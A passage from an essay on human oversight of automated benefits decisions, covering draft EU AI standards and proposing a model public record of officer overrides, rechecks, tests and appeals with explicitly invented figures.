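- Part 3, on human oversight, appeared as a draft in August 2026. Comments closed on 7 October, according to DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the German standards body's listing.

The headings of Part 3 are promising. They include the time a person has to react, overload, tests for automation bias, and separate functions to disregard, override and reverse an output. Another heading, for remote biometric identification, is about keeping manual reviewers independent of each other or of the system, a point on which the Act is vague. Part 1 lists "natural persons involved in review" as something to log, but only under biometric identification. A provider of benefits software might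 therefore be able to conform without designing its logs to show who reviewed a refusal.

Both drafts could still change. The standard is also mainly for organisations that build AI systems or put them into service, so it is unlikely to make a benefits office publish its officers' results. Buying the oversight draft to read it costs at least €105.20.

On 27 November 2026, the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, announced that she wanted more openness about how EU standards for AI are developed (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). She found no maladministration, according to the case entry for the European Commission's reply (2026).

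### A model record for the benefits office

The table is a model public record for the well-run version of the benefits office. In one year, the office's program proposed refusing 2,500 claims and paying 7,500. All the figures are invented.

| Field | Check before refusal | Appeal | Stop control | False impression it prevents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the tool does | Officer approves the refusal or overrides it and pays | Officer decides the claim afresh | Halts all refusals | That a "human in the loop" can always change the result |
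| Who holds it | Two trained officers (1.5 full-time posts) | An officer new to the case | The benefits manager | That there are enough people to do the work |
| What they see | Payroll data, the rule applied and the claimant's letters; they can phone the claimant | The same, plus the claimant's account of what went wrong | Daily refusal totals and the results of rechecks | That the reviewer must know more than the program |
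| Median time per case | 55 minutes | 2 hours | 20 minutes to halt refusals | That a signature means somebody read the file |
| Cases reviewed | All 2,500 proposed refusals; no payments | All 150 appeals | – | That a person checks every decision |
| Overrides | 240 | Counted under appeals upheld | Used once | That reviewers use their authority, if they never do |
| Overrides later judged right | 48 of 60 rechecked | Not rechecked | Yes; the payroll data were faulty | That every change is a correction |
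| Approvals later judged wrong | 10 of 200 rechecked | Not rechecked | – | That officers find all the errors |
| Test errors caught | 36 of 50 | Not tested | – | That officers with few overrides must be missing errors, or that they must be alert |
| Appeals upheld | – | 45 of 150 | – | That refusals hold up whenever somebody looks again |
| Date last tested | 9 September 2026: a changed result reached the payment system | Never | 14 May 2026: a drill stopped all refusals | That a tool works because the manual describes it |

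Outside staff recheck a random selection of files without seeing the program's output, as in the earlier check of 200 approved refusals. They should also phone some of the claimants. Otherwise they would confirm every mistake that the file does not reveal, as a recheck of Robodebt files that lacked payslips would have done.

The share of overrides later judged right is the most informative figure. If both kinds of error matter equally, review helps whenever more than half of the overrides are right. Here, 80% of the rechecked overrides were right. If that rate holds for all 240, the officers corrected about 192 wrong refusals and wrongly paid about 48 claims, which left about 144 fewer errors. Because the recheck covered only 60 files, the true share could differ from 80%, but it is probably between 68% and 88%.

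If 5% of the 2,260 refusals the officers approved were wrong, they wrongly refused about 113 claimants, though with a sample of 200 rechecked approvals the number could plausibly be from 60 to 200. The program would then have proposed about 305 wrong refusals, of which the officers caught 63%. They caught 72% of the test errors, perhaps because invented errors are easier to spot, although the difference could also be chance.

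The record also includes the unflattering facts that nobody has tested the appeals procedure and nobody reviews payments. Readers can then ask the office when it plans to close these gaps. The manager of the badly run office would probably prefer to leave several fields blank, but on a standard form everyone can see the blanks.

### Objections to such a record

The staff time needed is a serious concern for small organisations. In the model office, rechecking 260 files and deciding 50 test claims at an hour each takes 310 hours, about an eighth of the time officers spend on review. Preparing the test claims takes more. The other figures come mostly from software logs and take little time to produce once someone has set up the report. A larger agency could use samples of about the same size, so the checks would take a far smaller share of its staff time. Small councils with the same software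 could pool their rechecks. A tool with little effect on anyone's life could have a much shorter record, and the EDPS likewise recommends lighter oversight where the risk is low.

Fraudulent applicants could learn little from most of the record's fields, such as the median review time or the number of successful appeals. But they could learn from one entry in the model that no officer looks at a claim once the program decides to pay it. The office could respond by checking a random selection of payments and announcing that it does so, without publishing the proportion. It should also keep secret the details of test claims and the data patterns that trigger a fraud check.

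Staff have more to fear because, with only two officers, each can work out the other's figures by subtracting their own from the team's total. If managers use the results to discipline people, officers may avoid difficult overrides or leave files open during lunch to improve their times. The office should therefore publish only team figures and not use test errors to punish individuals. Cobbe and colleagues recommend recording who looks at sensitive logs, which would help staff notice if a manager went through one officer's times.

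A record can also protect officers from unfair blame. If it shows that managers allowed six minutes per file, the public can see that a missed letter was not simply due to the officer's carelessness. Green argues that agency leaders should not be able to blame staff for failing at oversight that nobody had shown to be feasible, though he would not shield them from all blame.

Published figures can become targets. If a minister decided that 240 overrides were too few, officers might add 100 by changing refusals more or less at random. Only about five of these changes would be right, and the share of overrides judged right would fall from 80% to 58%. Officers under pressure to raise that share could override only the 60 most obvious errors. All 60 might be right, but the rechecks would then find that 10% of approvals were wrong instead of 5%. Officers would find it hard to manipulate both figures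 at once if somebody else chose the sample and did the rechecking. The EDPS lists override frequency as a possible performance indicator, and an institution that adopts it should also measure whether the overrides were right.

Few claimants will read the records, so the office could help them more by stating in each refusal letter who reviewed the claim, what evidence that person saw, and how to correct it. It is enough for a few persistent readers, such as auditors, journalists, welfare advisers and members of parliament, to read the full record. They will find it more useful if every office fills in the same short form, because they can then compare offices. But Cobbe and colleagues rightly warn that transparency achieves little without the power to act on it. Legislators could supply that power by making a system's continued use depend on its results. For example, if most overrides turned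 out to be wrong two years in a row, the office would have to change its review procedure or seek approval again.

### What could go to an auditor

An office does not need to publish everything that outsiders should be able to check. An independent auditor could receive:

- figures for individual officers, and the times at which they opened and closed files;
- the test claims and the errors in them;
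- the proportion of payments the office checks;
- the complete files behind the rechecked decisions;
- results for groups so small that readers could identify claimants.

The public should still get the team's totals, the time per case, the number of cases, the results of the rechecks and the dates of the last tests. These contain little that a fraudster could use, and without them readers would have to trust a description. The auditor should publish an opinion on whether the totals match the logs, choose the files for rechecking, and test the override personally by changing a result and following the case until the money arrives.
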